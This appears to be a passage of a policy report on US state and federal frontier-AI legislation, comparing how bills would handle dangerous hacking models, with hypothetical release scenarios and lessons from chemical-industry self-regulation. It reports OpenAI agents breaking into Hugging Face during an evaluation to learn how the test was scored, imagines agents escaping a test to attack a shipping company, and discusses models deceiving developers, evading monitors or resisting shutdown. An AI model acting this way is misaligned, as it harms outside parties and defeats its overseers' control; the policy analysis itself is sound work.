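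California also considered requiring annual audits. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have started them in 2030, to give the new industry of AI auditors time to grow, according to an Assembly committee's analysis (California State Assembly). Legislators removed the requirement before the final vote. CSIS concludes from such changes that the strictest state proposals have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. Illinois is a partial exception to this pattern.

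#### California's laws on auditors

In September 2026 California enacted two laws about AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405. AB 1405 originally would have required auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. SB 813 originally would have let the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence in some lawsuits over injuries or property damage. It is unclear how much of SB 813's original plan survived amendment.

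As introduced, neither bill required frontier developers to hire an auditor. Their main effect on hacking models might be indirect, through training more auditors to examine frontier developers, which Illinois will need in 2028. The legal defence was the riskier part of the original SB 813, because a certifier that depends on developers for its income has a reason to be lenient.

### Which incidents the laws cover

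The three laws list the same four types of "critical safety incident," and three of the four types require actual harm. If someone stole the weights of a leading hacking model, the theft would count as an incident only after it had led to death or bodily injury. By then the developer might have lost its best chance to warn potential victims.

The fourth definition covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception counts only if it occurs outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

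OpenAI may not have had to report the July attack on Hugging Face under these definitions. The attack seems to have hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so only the fourth definition could apply. California could argue that the evaluation was meant to test hacking, not to encourage agents to evade OpenAI's controls. OpenAI could reply that breaking into an outside company to learn how a test is scored is not deceiving the developer.

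If the duty applied from 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its agents were probably responsible, California's deadline was 4 August. A 72-hour limit like New York's would have ended on 23 July.

The public can't easily find out whether OpenAI filed a report. People can't get incident reports through public records requests, although the state can share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions (CalMatters, 2025). Some secrecy is reasonable because a report might describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies report what they should.

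Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable schedule. They could alert the office to dangers that arise before release, though the law does not give the office power to stop the work they describe.

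### What a year of SB 53 has shown

Two think tanks reviewed the state laws in the autumn of 2026, and both approved of starting with disclosure. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), by John Bailey of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can, and credits it with holding developers to safety commitments.

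*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, calls SB 53 a "critical first step" but puts more emphasis on what is missing. It recommends that California strengthen outside evaluation and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also notes that some risks have become real since the law passed, with models exploiting unknown flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. Some of the report's contributors have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the Office of Emergency Services.

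Bailey's argument is a good reason not to write a fixed hacking test into a statute, since advances in models can make such a test outdated within months. It is a weaker reason to leave out audits or inspection powers, which don't depend on any particular test. The Carnegie report's title is rather generous to SB 53, because the law relies on companies to write and apply their own frameworks but gives the state few ways to verify what they report.

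It is hard to tell whether SB 53 has changed what companies do. OpenAI and Anthropic already published system cards before the law. Google had improved the timing of its safety documents by November 2025, after Newsom signed SB 53 but before it took effect, so either the law or earlier public criticism could explain the change. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries of incidents, and the attorney general must produce summaries of whistleblower reports. If the first incident summary lists no critical safety incidents in a year that included the attack on Hugging Face, then probably either the law defines such incidents too narrowly or companies are not reporting what they should.

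## How wide is the gap, and which parts would the bills before Congress close?

In December 2026, a company could release a model that can break into hardened systems without anyone outside the company having tested it. The European Commission could withdraw the model afterwards, and the US Commerce Department might try to restrict it with export controls. Bills before Congress would add a compulsory government test, clearer emergency powers and faster incident reports. No single bill would do all three well, and several would not cover small developers or accidents during testing.

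### One model under the existing rules

A hypothetical US company earns $900 million a year from AI and has used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model. On 1 March 2027, its tests show that the model can exploit hardened systems without human help. The company plans to give the model to partner banks and power companies in the United States and Europe 45 days later, on 15 April.

The company earns enough to have the full duties of a large developer under the state laws. Training the model also took 20 times the computation at which EU law presumes systemic risk. Training passed that threshold when it was 5% complete, so the company should have notified the Commission long before March.

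| Rule | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who outside the company can stop the release | Maximum penalty | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own framework | The company | The company | Nobody | None | Whatever the company publishes |
| Agreement with CAISI or UK AISI | Nobody | The government body, if the company agrees | Nobody | None | Often something from UK AISI, little from CAISI |
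| Executive Order 14409 | The NSA director, in secret | Federal officials, if the company agrees | Nobody | None | Nothing, unless someone discloses it |
| US export controls | The Commerce Department, without a published rule | Nobody has to | The Commerce Department, for foreign users | Criminal and civil penalties | Perhaps nothing until users lose access |
| EU AI Act | The law for computation, the company for risk tiers | The company, usually with outside evaluators if it signed the Code; the Commission may also test | The Commission, within the EU | 3% of turnover, here $27 million | Little at first, since the detailed report goes to the AI Office |
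| California and New York | The law for computation, the company for capabilities | The company | Nobody | $1 million per violation; $3 million for repeats in New York | The framework and a summary of the risk assessments |
| Illinois | Same | The company; an auditor checks compliance from 2028 | Nobody | Same as New York | Same, with the framework and audit summary from 2028 |

A voluntary government review could take the full 30 days and still end before the partners get the model. If the company declines the review, the state laws require it only to publish its report by 15 April. In Europe, a company that signed the Code could send a short report on 15 April and the full one by 6 May. A company that refused every voluntary test and wrote a modest framework might therefore release the model on schedule without breaking any law.

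### A compulsory review by the NSA

The American AI Security Act would change this most directly. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced it in the House on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would have to give the NSA access to covered models before first releasing them, and again before deploying a substantially modified version. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyber attacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The Commerce Department would write the detailed rules with the Defense Department and the NSA.

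The agency would have 30 days, extendable once by another 30, as New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public* also reports. The developer could generally deploy the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations, but it could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

If the invented company submitted its model on 1 March, the first 30 days would end on 31 March, leaving 15 days for repairs before the planned release on 15 April. An extended review would end on 30 April, 15 days after the planned release, and repairs could add more time. If the NSA had not finished by 30 April, the company could release the model. This timeline assumes that giving a model to partners counts as its first release.

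This is close to preclearance, except that a missed deadline works like an approval. The deadline protects developers from an agency that never decides, but an overworked NSA could let a dangerous model through without finishing the tests.

Reviews could also be frequent. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, so a company working at that pace could have a model under review for 60 of every 75 days. The delay would usually be shorter than 60 days, because the company can prepare its next model during a review.

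Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviewers. His argument is a good one when testing for hacking abilities, because the NSA knows attacks that no private tester has seen. But the agency also breaks into foreign networks, so it has its own uses for any zero-days that a developer's model finds.

Other bills would have the federal government do the testing. A 2025 bill described in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would have the Energy Department evaluate models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using classified tests where necessary. H.R. 9363, a House bill, would provide for federal evaluations of American and foreign systems but keep testing standards voluntary.

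### The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders

The main bipartisan proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. It resembles the state laws but goes further in several ways. A new under secretary of commerce would set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so developers could no longer decide their contents entirely for themselves. Developers that break the transparency rules could face a penalty of $1 million for each day the violation lasts. A report 30 days late could cost $30 million, which is more than the maximum EU fine for the invented company.

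The FRONTIER Act also defines catastrophic risk more broadly than the state laws do. Under the state laws, hacking counts only if the model attacks without meaningful human oversight. The Act also counts help with a cyber weapon that is not publicly available, so it would cover a criminal who used the model to write an exploit and then directed the attack himself. A single incident must still cause more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

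Duties depend on a company's size over the previous three years:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Also a framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
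| Very large | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Also a licensed verifier that judges whether the safeguards are adequate |

If the invented company has spent $1.5 billion on AI in three years, it is a large developer. But it has earned at most about $2.7 billion, so it doesn't need a licensed verifier, which would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours if it found an imminent catastrophic risk. Without a verifier, Commerce could still learn of the danger from the company's confidential summaries of risks from internal use, but those are normally due every three months.

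Even for the largest companies, the verifier has limited power. It recommends corrections, and the company must answer within 14 days. The bill penalizes a company that doesn't answer, but sets no clear penalty for one that answers and rejects the recommendations.

If Commerce did learn of the danger, the secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, internal use or release, but only if the model posed a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Strong hacking ability alone might not meet that standard, since the company could argue that vetted partners and good safeguards keep the risk low.

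An order served on 10 April might work like this:

1. The first order is provisional and lasts at most 45 days, until 25 May. The company normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. The company can ask for a hearing by 20 April. Commerce must decide within 30 days of receiving the request and has to justify its order with evidence.
3. Commerce can then issue a final order with written findings. If it did so on 24 May, the order would last 90 days, until 22 August, and Commerce could renew it on the basis of new findings.

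Without a renewal, the release would come about four months late. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring up to ten years in prison.

The bill's procedure would address many complaints about the restriction of Anthropic's models in June. Commerce would have to state its reasons and the conditions for lifting an order, and publish every final order. But courts could not review a provisional order before a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The June restriction lasted 18 days, so the government could impose and lift a similar restriction under this bill without a judge examining the evidence.

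The bill also makes this procedure the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. That would rule out another export-control letter on the same ground, though the government might still send one if it said its concern was Chinese access.

Partners could get the model without the public hearing about it. If a release is confidential for security reasons, the company may send its report to the under secretary and wait to publish the report until it first releases the model without those terms.

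#### How Commerce could hear sooner

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Texas Republican Nathaniel Moran, would give the Commerce Department earlier warning. Commerce would designate models by their capabilities, and developers would have seven days to report certain discoveries. These include discovering that a model can support attacks on critical infrastructure, according to the Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*.

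If Commerce had designated the hypothetical model, the company's report would have been due on 8 March, 38 days before the partners got access. The bill does not appear to let Commerce stop a release. Combined with the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, its reporting requirement could let officials learn about a dangerous model while they still had time to act.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Moran also joined Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, in proposing the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security would require companies to keep the ability to cut off users, disable a model's access or shut the model down. After certain incidents, the department could order a company to take these steps.

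The incidents include a model resisting shutdown, hiding its actions from monitors or escaping control. Unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage also counts. These thresholds are much lower than the FRONTIER Act's, but the incident must already have happened. The bill would therefore not stop the invented company from releasing its model on 15 April, however well the model could hack.

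The bill might not cover the model for some time afterwards either. It requires that training cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices and that the company earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. The invented model would meet the first condition, since training it would cost about $280 million if a chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second rents for $2 an hour. But if "such technology" refers to each model separately, a new model can't meet the second condition in its first year because it had no revenue the year before. The department could fix this, since the bill tells it to update the definitions within 90 days.

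An order would take effect as soon as it arrived. The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, and the department would have five days to answer. If it did not answer, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day. At that rate, the hypothetical company would owe more than its yearly revenue after 45 days.

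### What Anthropic and OpenAI propose

Anthropic has drafted its own bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to test models, publish safety plans, protect whistleblowers and report major incidents, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). In the policy paper behind the draft, the rules apply to developers of very large models if their yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their yearly AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. The invented company would be covered because of its revenue.

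Outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would review each developer regularly and would have to report any imminent danger within 72 hours. Commerce could then ask a federal judge in Washington, DC, to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend one. Commerce would need to show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a cyber attack, a biological weapon or a model escaping control.

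If an evaluator recognised such a danger on 10 March, Commerce would hear by 13 March and have 33 days to persuade a judge before the release. That is probably enough time if the evaluator happens to be looking at the right model. Requiring a judge's approval would prevent mistakes like restricting a model over a minor jailbreak, but it would also slow the government when the danger is real. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the rule, since the commerce secretary shut down its best models with a single letter in June, but other developers would benefit too.

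OpenAI's proposal is less specific. It calls for shared capability thresholds that developers would cross only after proving that their safeguards are adequate. If one threshold were the ability to exploit hardened systems, the invented company would have had to provide that proof before 1 March, while it was still training the model. This would protect against accidents during testing as well as misuse after release. But the proposal is a call to other companies, not a draft law, and it is unclear who would judge the proof or punish a company that offered none.

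| Proposal | Who sets the threshold | Who tests | Who can stop a release | Maximum penalty | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The Commerce Department, with defence officials | The NSA | The NSA, within its deadline | Unclear | Unclear |
| FRONTIER Act | The law for computation, the company for capabilities under federal minimum rules | The company; verifiers for the largest | The commerce secretary, in an emergency | $10 million a day for defying an order | Model reports, audit summaries and final orders |
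| AI Kill Switch Act | The law and Homeland Security | Nobody has to | Nobody in advance; Homeland Security after an incident | $20 million a day for defying an order | Little; the company tells affected users where it can |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department | The company | Nobody | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic's draft | The law | The company and registered evaluators | A federal judge, if Commerce asks | Unclear | Safety plans and model reports |

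### Open weights from a small company

Suppose a company with only $15 million in yearly revenue has trained an equally capable model. It has spent $600 million of its investors' money over three years and plans to publish the weights on 15 April.

The EU's AI Act would apply in full if the company offered the model in Europe, because the Act's duties don't depend on revenue. But an order to withdraw the model would come too late for copies already downloaded. The state laws would require a short public report, though their main penalty clauses cover only large developers. The White House's voluntary framework appears to leave out open-weight models.

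The FRONTIER Act would be a real improvement. The small company would have to report on the model and could face daily penalties if it didn't. Commerce could forbid publication, but the order would have to arrive by 15 April to have much effect. Because the company wouldn't have a verifier or be required to report on internal risks, Commerce might not learn about the model until the day anyone could download it.

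The American AI Security Act could provide the test that is missing here, if Commerce's rules cover small developers. But its deadline would be much more dangerous for this model than for a closed one. If the NSA missed the deadline, the company could publish the weights, and they could not be recalled even if the model was later found to be dangerous. Congress could address this by removing the automatic permission for open weights, although a slow agency could then block a harmless model indefinitely.

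The AI Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's draft would both leave the company out because of its size. The kill switch would not help much anyway, since the company can't shut down copies on other people's computers.

A more efficient developer could escape most of these rules by staying below 10^26 operations. The FRONTIER Act lets the under secretary raise that threshold but not lower it, even if smaller models become dangerous. Moran's reporting bill is more flexible because it designates models by what they can do.

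Foreign developers are another problem. The FRONTIER Act covers companies in foreign commerce, but a US court would find it hard to collect a fine from Moonshot AI in Beijing. Gottheimer's China FIREWALL Act would keep Chinese open-weight models off federal devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, but it would not stop criminals from using those models to attack Americans.

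### Damage during an internal test

For the last case, suppose the first company never releases its model. On 20 March its agents escape from a hacking test, break into a shipping company and cause $150 million in damage, but nobody is hurt.

The state laws would probably not require an incident report, because the damage is far below $1 billion. A state could still seek a penalty if the company had broken its own framework's rules on internal use. In Europe, the Commission and some lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act applies to such a test.

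The FRONTIER Act would require a company to report any loss of control of a model within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened, even if it did no damage or happened during testing. However, the bill does not define "loss of control", so a company could argue that agents attacking the wrong target were still following its instructions. If the agents' behaviour showed that a much larger attack was likely, Commerce could also restrict the model's internal use. Moran's reporting bill covers attempts to evade human oversight, so it would probably require a report within seven days of the discovery if Commerce had designated the model.

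The AI Kill Switch Act seems to miss this case, although the damage exceeds its $100 million threshold. The bill counts only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and it covers systems that a company offers to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began during a test with an unreleased model. The gap is surprising because Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in that attack.

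The only argument against applying the red-teaming exception is that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and a shipping company's network is not part of one. It would be safer for the bill to state that the exception ends when a model affects anyone outside the test.

The American AI Security Act would have no effect on 20 March, because its review is tied to a model's release. Anthropic's draft lists a model's escape among the dangers that can justify a court order, but it requires an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, which $150 million in past damage would not prove.

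### The dispute over state law

Preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, is probably the hardest part of the FRONTIER Act to agree on. The July text would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning outside audits, incident reports and transparency about catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

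For most large developers, the federal rules would be stricter than the state rules they replaced, and state attorneys general could help enforce them. But some companies would have fewer duties than before. If the invented company had spent only $800 million on AI in three years, it would not be a large developer under the FRONTIER Act and would need no safety framework. It would still be large under California law because of its revenue, but California could no longer enforce its own requirement.

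The July text does not protect whistleblowers, but it does not list whistleblower protections among the areas where states may not legislate, so California's would probably survive. Obernolte's separate whistleblower bill has been in committee since May 2025.

The preemption clause has already been narrowed once. The June draft that led to the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*), as well as a California law on disclosing training data (Washington Examiner, *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). Many companies and Trump officials want preemption because they dislike different rules in every state. Members of both parties oppose it, including the Texas Republican Chip Roy, who called it a "non-starter".

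On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a rewritten bill that would make the federal rules a minimum. States could keep laws that protect people more, but the federal rules would override weaker ones. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to a Politico report cited by Lau and colleagues. She had not published the full text by late November, and Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

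A federal minimum would solve the problem of the company that spent $800 million, because California could keep its framework requirement. But developers would get much less of what they wanted from a federal law, because every state could still add stricter rules. Courts might also have to decide which law protects people more when a state law has a shorter deadline but a narrower definition of an incident than the federal one.

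### Prospects after the election

Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. The old Congress sits until 3 January, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wants to pass the AI Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ends. The bill was still in committee in late November.

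The Democrats' new majorities are too small to pass most bills alone. Senate rules usually require 60 votes to end debate, four more than the Democrats have. President Trump could also veto a bill, and his June order rejected compulsory preclearance under the voluntary process. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Obernolte's support for Trahan's rewritten bill therefore matters more than the House result suggests.

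Lieu is drafting a bill that would set a federal minimum for testing, audits and disclosure, and he would reject any bill that stopped states from going further. Democrats won full control of six more state governments, so developers may soon face more state laws. This could make companies more eager for a federal law but give Democrats less reason to accept one that blocks state laws.

Gottheimer suggested that the next House start smaller, with national security and critical infrastructure, where he sees a better chance of agreement. Committees could still slow this down, because the three main House bills are spread across four of them. Some incoming chairs are also lobbying against a single AI panel because they want to keep control of their own subjects.

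Even if Congress agreed on a bill quickly, the law would take time to have much effect. If Trump signed the FRONTIER Act on 1 July 2027, its emergency powers would apply immediately, but large developers' frameworks would not be due until July 2028, and the licensed verifiers would start work after that.

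## What are the arguments for and against binding rules?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want Congress to make some of their duties compulsory, but they disagree about whether the government should be able to stop a release. On 2 June 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law that would require CAISI to test the most capable models before public release but would not let it block them (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). Eight days later, Anthropic proposed letting the government block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said Anthropic's ideas went far beyond anything under serious consideration in Washington.

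The best arguments for binding rules concern companies' incentives, while the best arguments against them concern governments' abilities and motives.

### The problems with relying on promises

A developer that decides whether to release its own model has a conflict of interest, because it earns the revenue while others bear much of the harm if it decides badly. Even an honest company may interpret an unclear test result in its own favor. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) concedes that "self-assessment is not enough". The best reply is that a company knows its model better than any outsider and would suffer badly from a disaster. That is a good reason to let the company run the tests, but someone else could still decide whether the results are good enough.

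Competition makes the problem worse, because a company that waits three months may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. A law removes this disadvantage by making every company it covers wait. Critics can answer that an American law would not cover Moonshot AI in Beijing, so careful American companies might lose customers to Chinese ones. This objection is serious for open-weight models but weaker for closed ones, since a country can require foreign companies to follow its rules if they want to sell there, as the EU does.

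Companies can also rewrite their promises, and several have weakened their pledges to pause. Legislatures rewrite laws too, as New York did when it dropped its ban on unreasonable risk, but they have to do so in public, and a company can't change an inconvenient law by itself. A badly designed law may last for years, however, while a company can correct a badly designed promise in a day.

Finally, voluntary commitments don't bind a company that hasn't made any. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that when UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, its safeguards blocked neither exploit writing nor attacks. Supporters of voluntary commitments have no good answer to this problem, although a national law would also not cover many foreign developers.

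### What happened in the chemical industry

The US chemical industry once tried something similar to AI safety frameworks. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and the public came to distrust chemical companies in general. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, but each company set its own targets for reducing pollution and graded its own progress. No outsider had to check the grades, and in the programme's first decade the association never expelled a member for falling short.

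King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the programme worked. They followed 3,606 plants, owned by about 1,500 companies, from 1987 to 1996. US law already required these plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its danger, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much as a pound of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for a plant of its size and type.

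Companies in Responsible Care polluted more than comparable companies outside it and improved more slowly. King and Lenox were cautious about the slower improvement because the effect was no longer statistically significant once they controlled for lasting differences between companies, although that check could use only the few companies that joined or left after 1990. They were more confident that the programme had not made its members improve faster. The whole industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, so without a comparison group the programme could easily have looked like a success.

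Companies that pollute heavily may have joined voluntary programs because they had the most to gain from looking responsible. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem as adverse selection. AI seems different, since the developers with the most detailed frameworks also tend to do the most testing.

#### Later studies

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) studied 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001 and tried to correct for the fact that companies chose whether to join Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program. It estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, a worse result for the program than King and Lenox's.

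But the same two economists found that the programme reduced accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), one method gave an estimate of 2.99 fewer accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69.3%. Another gave only 0.66 fewer, which would be about 15% from the same starting rate, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The difference may arise because an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes headlines, while slow pollution mostly harms its neighbours. If so, AI developers' promises should work best against harms that quickly hurt the developer, such as the theft of its weights. They should work worst when a customer writes an exploit with the model and uses the exploit months later, because people may never connect the attack with the developer.

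By 2002 the industry had replaced the programme's old codes and added a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). From 2005 every member needed third-party certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, studied 821 plants and found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Li, Khanna and Vidovic, in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, found no significant effect on accidents either. Certification may have had an effect too small for these studies to detect. Still, the results are a reason not to expect auditors to fix a voluntary programme, since an auditor can confirm that a company has good procedures even if it pollutes as much as before.

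Self-regulation seems to have worked better in nuclear power. King and Lenox cite research that credits the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations with greatly reducing the risk of accidents. The institute twice gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission its own assessment of a plant, and in one case the commission ordered a shutdown. Nuclear operators also competed much less than AI developers do. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programmes use pressure from outside groups or the threat of regulation to discipline their members.

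Economists still disagree about whether voluntary pollution programmes work, and Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) note that some researchers consider them quite effective. The chemical industry is only one case, and King and Lenox could study it only because a law made plants report their emissions. Nobody has a comparable record of the harm that hacking models do. People who think voluntary commitments work should therefore want a disclosure law too, because the data could help them prove their case.

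### Thresholds that age and agencies without testers

A legal threshold can be out of date before it takes effect. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of the hacking tasks models could complete on their own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. If Congress took two years to pass and implement a law, task length would grow eightfold at the slower rate and about 34-fold at the faster one. A threshold written to cover only the most dangerous models might cover ordinary ones by the time it took effect.

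This is a good argument against writing a test score into a statute. Congress could instead tell an agency to keep the threshold current, and Anthropic proposes a review at least once a year. Khan warns that the companies with the most technical knowledge can influence an agency that is free to revise its standards. US agencies normally have to consult the public and give reasons before they change a binding rule, which limits that influence but takes time. Four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, officials still had not decided which incidents companies must report.

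Governments also lack people who can test frontier models. Khan estimates that a draft House bill implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, roughly ten times its current budget. She thinks hiring experts would strain the larger budget more than computing would, because AI companies can pay them far more. An agency that hires from those companies also needs rules to stop its staff from favouring a former or future employer.

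The shortage of testers is a better argument for hiring more of them than for doing without rules. Khan counts only about five frontier developers, and UK AISI already tests many leading models on less than $100 million a year. But if Congress overrode the state laws before CAISI had working tests, developers would temporarily have fewer enforceable duties than they have now.

### Delay, defenders and deadlines

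A review can also keep a model from people who would use it for defence. In June, the order against Anthropic's models cut off organisations that were using Mythos 5 to secure their software. A law could avoid most of this harm by giving vetted defenders the model during the review, but the model would then leave the developer's control before testing was finished.

A month's delay may also hurt defenders less than it seems. The partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing found flaws faster than people could check and fix them. A model that finds more flaws doesn't help much while thousands of known ones remain unfixed.

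A review meant to take a month could take a year if the reviewers are busy. OpenAI's blueprint would let a developer release its model without penalty if CAISI missed a deadline, and the American AI Security Act would also let a release go ahead after a late review. Khan objects that such a rule provides the least protection when the agency is busiest.

Suppose three companies submit models on the same day, each review takes one team 30 days, and the law allows 30 days for review. An agency with three teams would finish every review, but with only one team it would finish one, and the other two models would be released without a completed review. The deadline prevents endless delay, but it also makes the number of models reviewed depend on the agency's budget. Companies would have a reason to submit models at busy times or to answer testers' questions slowly. A law could discourage slow answers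 by starting the clock only once the testers have full access and pausing it while they wait for the developer.

Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission, which would help with an occasional rush but not with a permanent staff shortage. Except for open weights, where it would not work, a limited release might be better. If reviewers were late, vetted defenders would get the model, and the public would wait until the review was finished or a second, longer deadline passed.

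Under OpenAI's blueprint, a developer could reject CAISI's recommendations even if CAISI finished on time. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain its response. This would put real pressure on the developer, since ignoring a public warning would look terrible after an attack. But it could still release the model if it decided the warning was wrong.

### Small companies and political misuse

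Rules can favour large companies because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. If testing and audits cost $5 million a year, that would be 1% of revenue for a company that earns $500 million and 0.025% for one that earns $20 billion. Khan describes audits and compulsory evaluations as a "tollbooth" for a start-up about to reach the frontier. Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of proposing strict rules to lock in its dominance.

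Anthropic proposes exempting small companies, which would protect most start-ups but would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model. The government could instead test such a model at public expense, which would spare the company much of the cost. Anthropic may well benefit from its proposal, but that does not show whether the proposal is good.

The trade group CCIA argues more broadly that state AI laws are costly. It estimates that overriding them would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, based on its own assumptions. The estimate covers state AI laws in general, so it is weak evidence against safety rules for a handful of frontier developers.

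Officials might also use a review to punish a company they dislike or help one they favour. This fear is reasonable because Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in June restricted the models without a published standard. But he relied on existing law, so without new rules the Commerce Department could try the same thing again.

A new law could make such misuse harder. Anthropic's suggested safeguards include equal standards for equally capable models, fast court review, and a ban on treating a developer differently for reasons unrelated to its models' risks. These safeguards would help much less if officials could avoid them by using export controls.

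### If others will catch up, is restraint futile?

Another objection is that holding back a model achieves little because open-weight developers will soon publish one that is just as good. OpenAI partly accepts this reasoning in its framework's clause on rivals' releases.

In July 2026 AISI estimated how long open models take to catch up with closed ones at hacking. It gave models 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and compared open models with earlier closed ones that succeeded about equally often. GLM-5.2, an open model released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of just under seven months. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than tasks.

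The estimate rests mainly on GLM-5.2 and one other open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI did not try especially hard to get the best performance from either, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. The open models were also cheaper. A long attempt on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though it did not get as far. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got past the refusals by asking again.

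AISI warned that the lag between frontier and open models might not hold for Mythos Preview, which was a large jump in ability. Anthropic announced that model in April, so with a lag of four to seven months, an equally good open model would have appeared between August and November. In June, AISI's Andrew Strait said open models might be only five to seven months behind, according to *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026).

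The evidence since then is mixed. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones range in July, earlier than the estimate would suggest, but only once in ten runs. It was much further behind at writing exploits. The Decoder suggests distillation may explain this gap. If Kimi K3 learned partly from closed models that refuse to write exploits, their refusals may also have slowed open-weight developers.

Restraint therefore has some effect, but it probably delays similar open models by only months. If the same lag applied to GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September, a similar open model would appear between January and April 2027. Whether the delay is worth the drawbacks of restraint depends on how defenders use the time.

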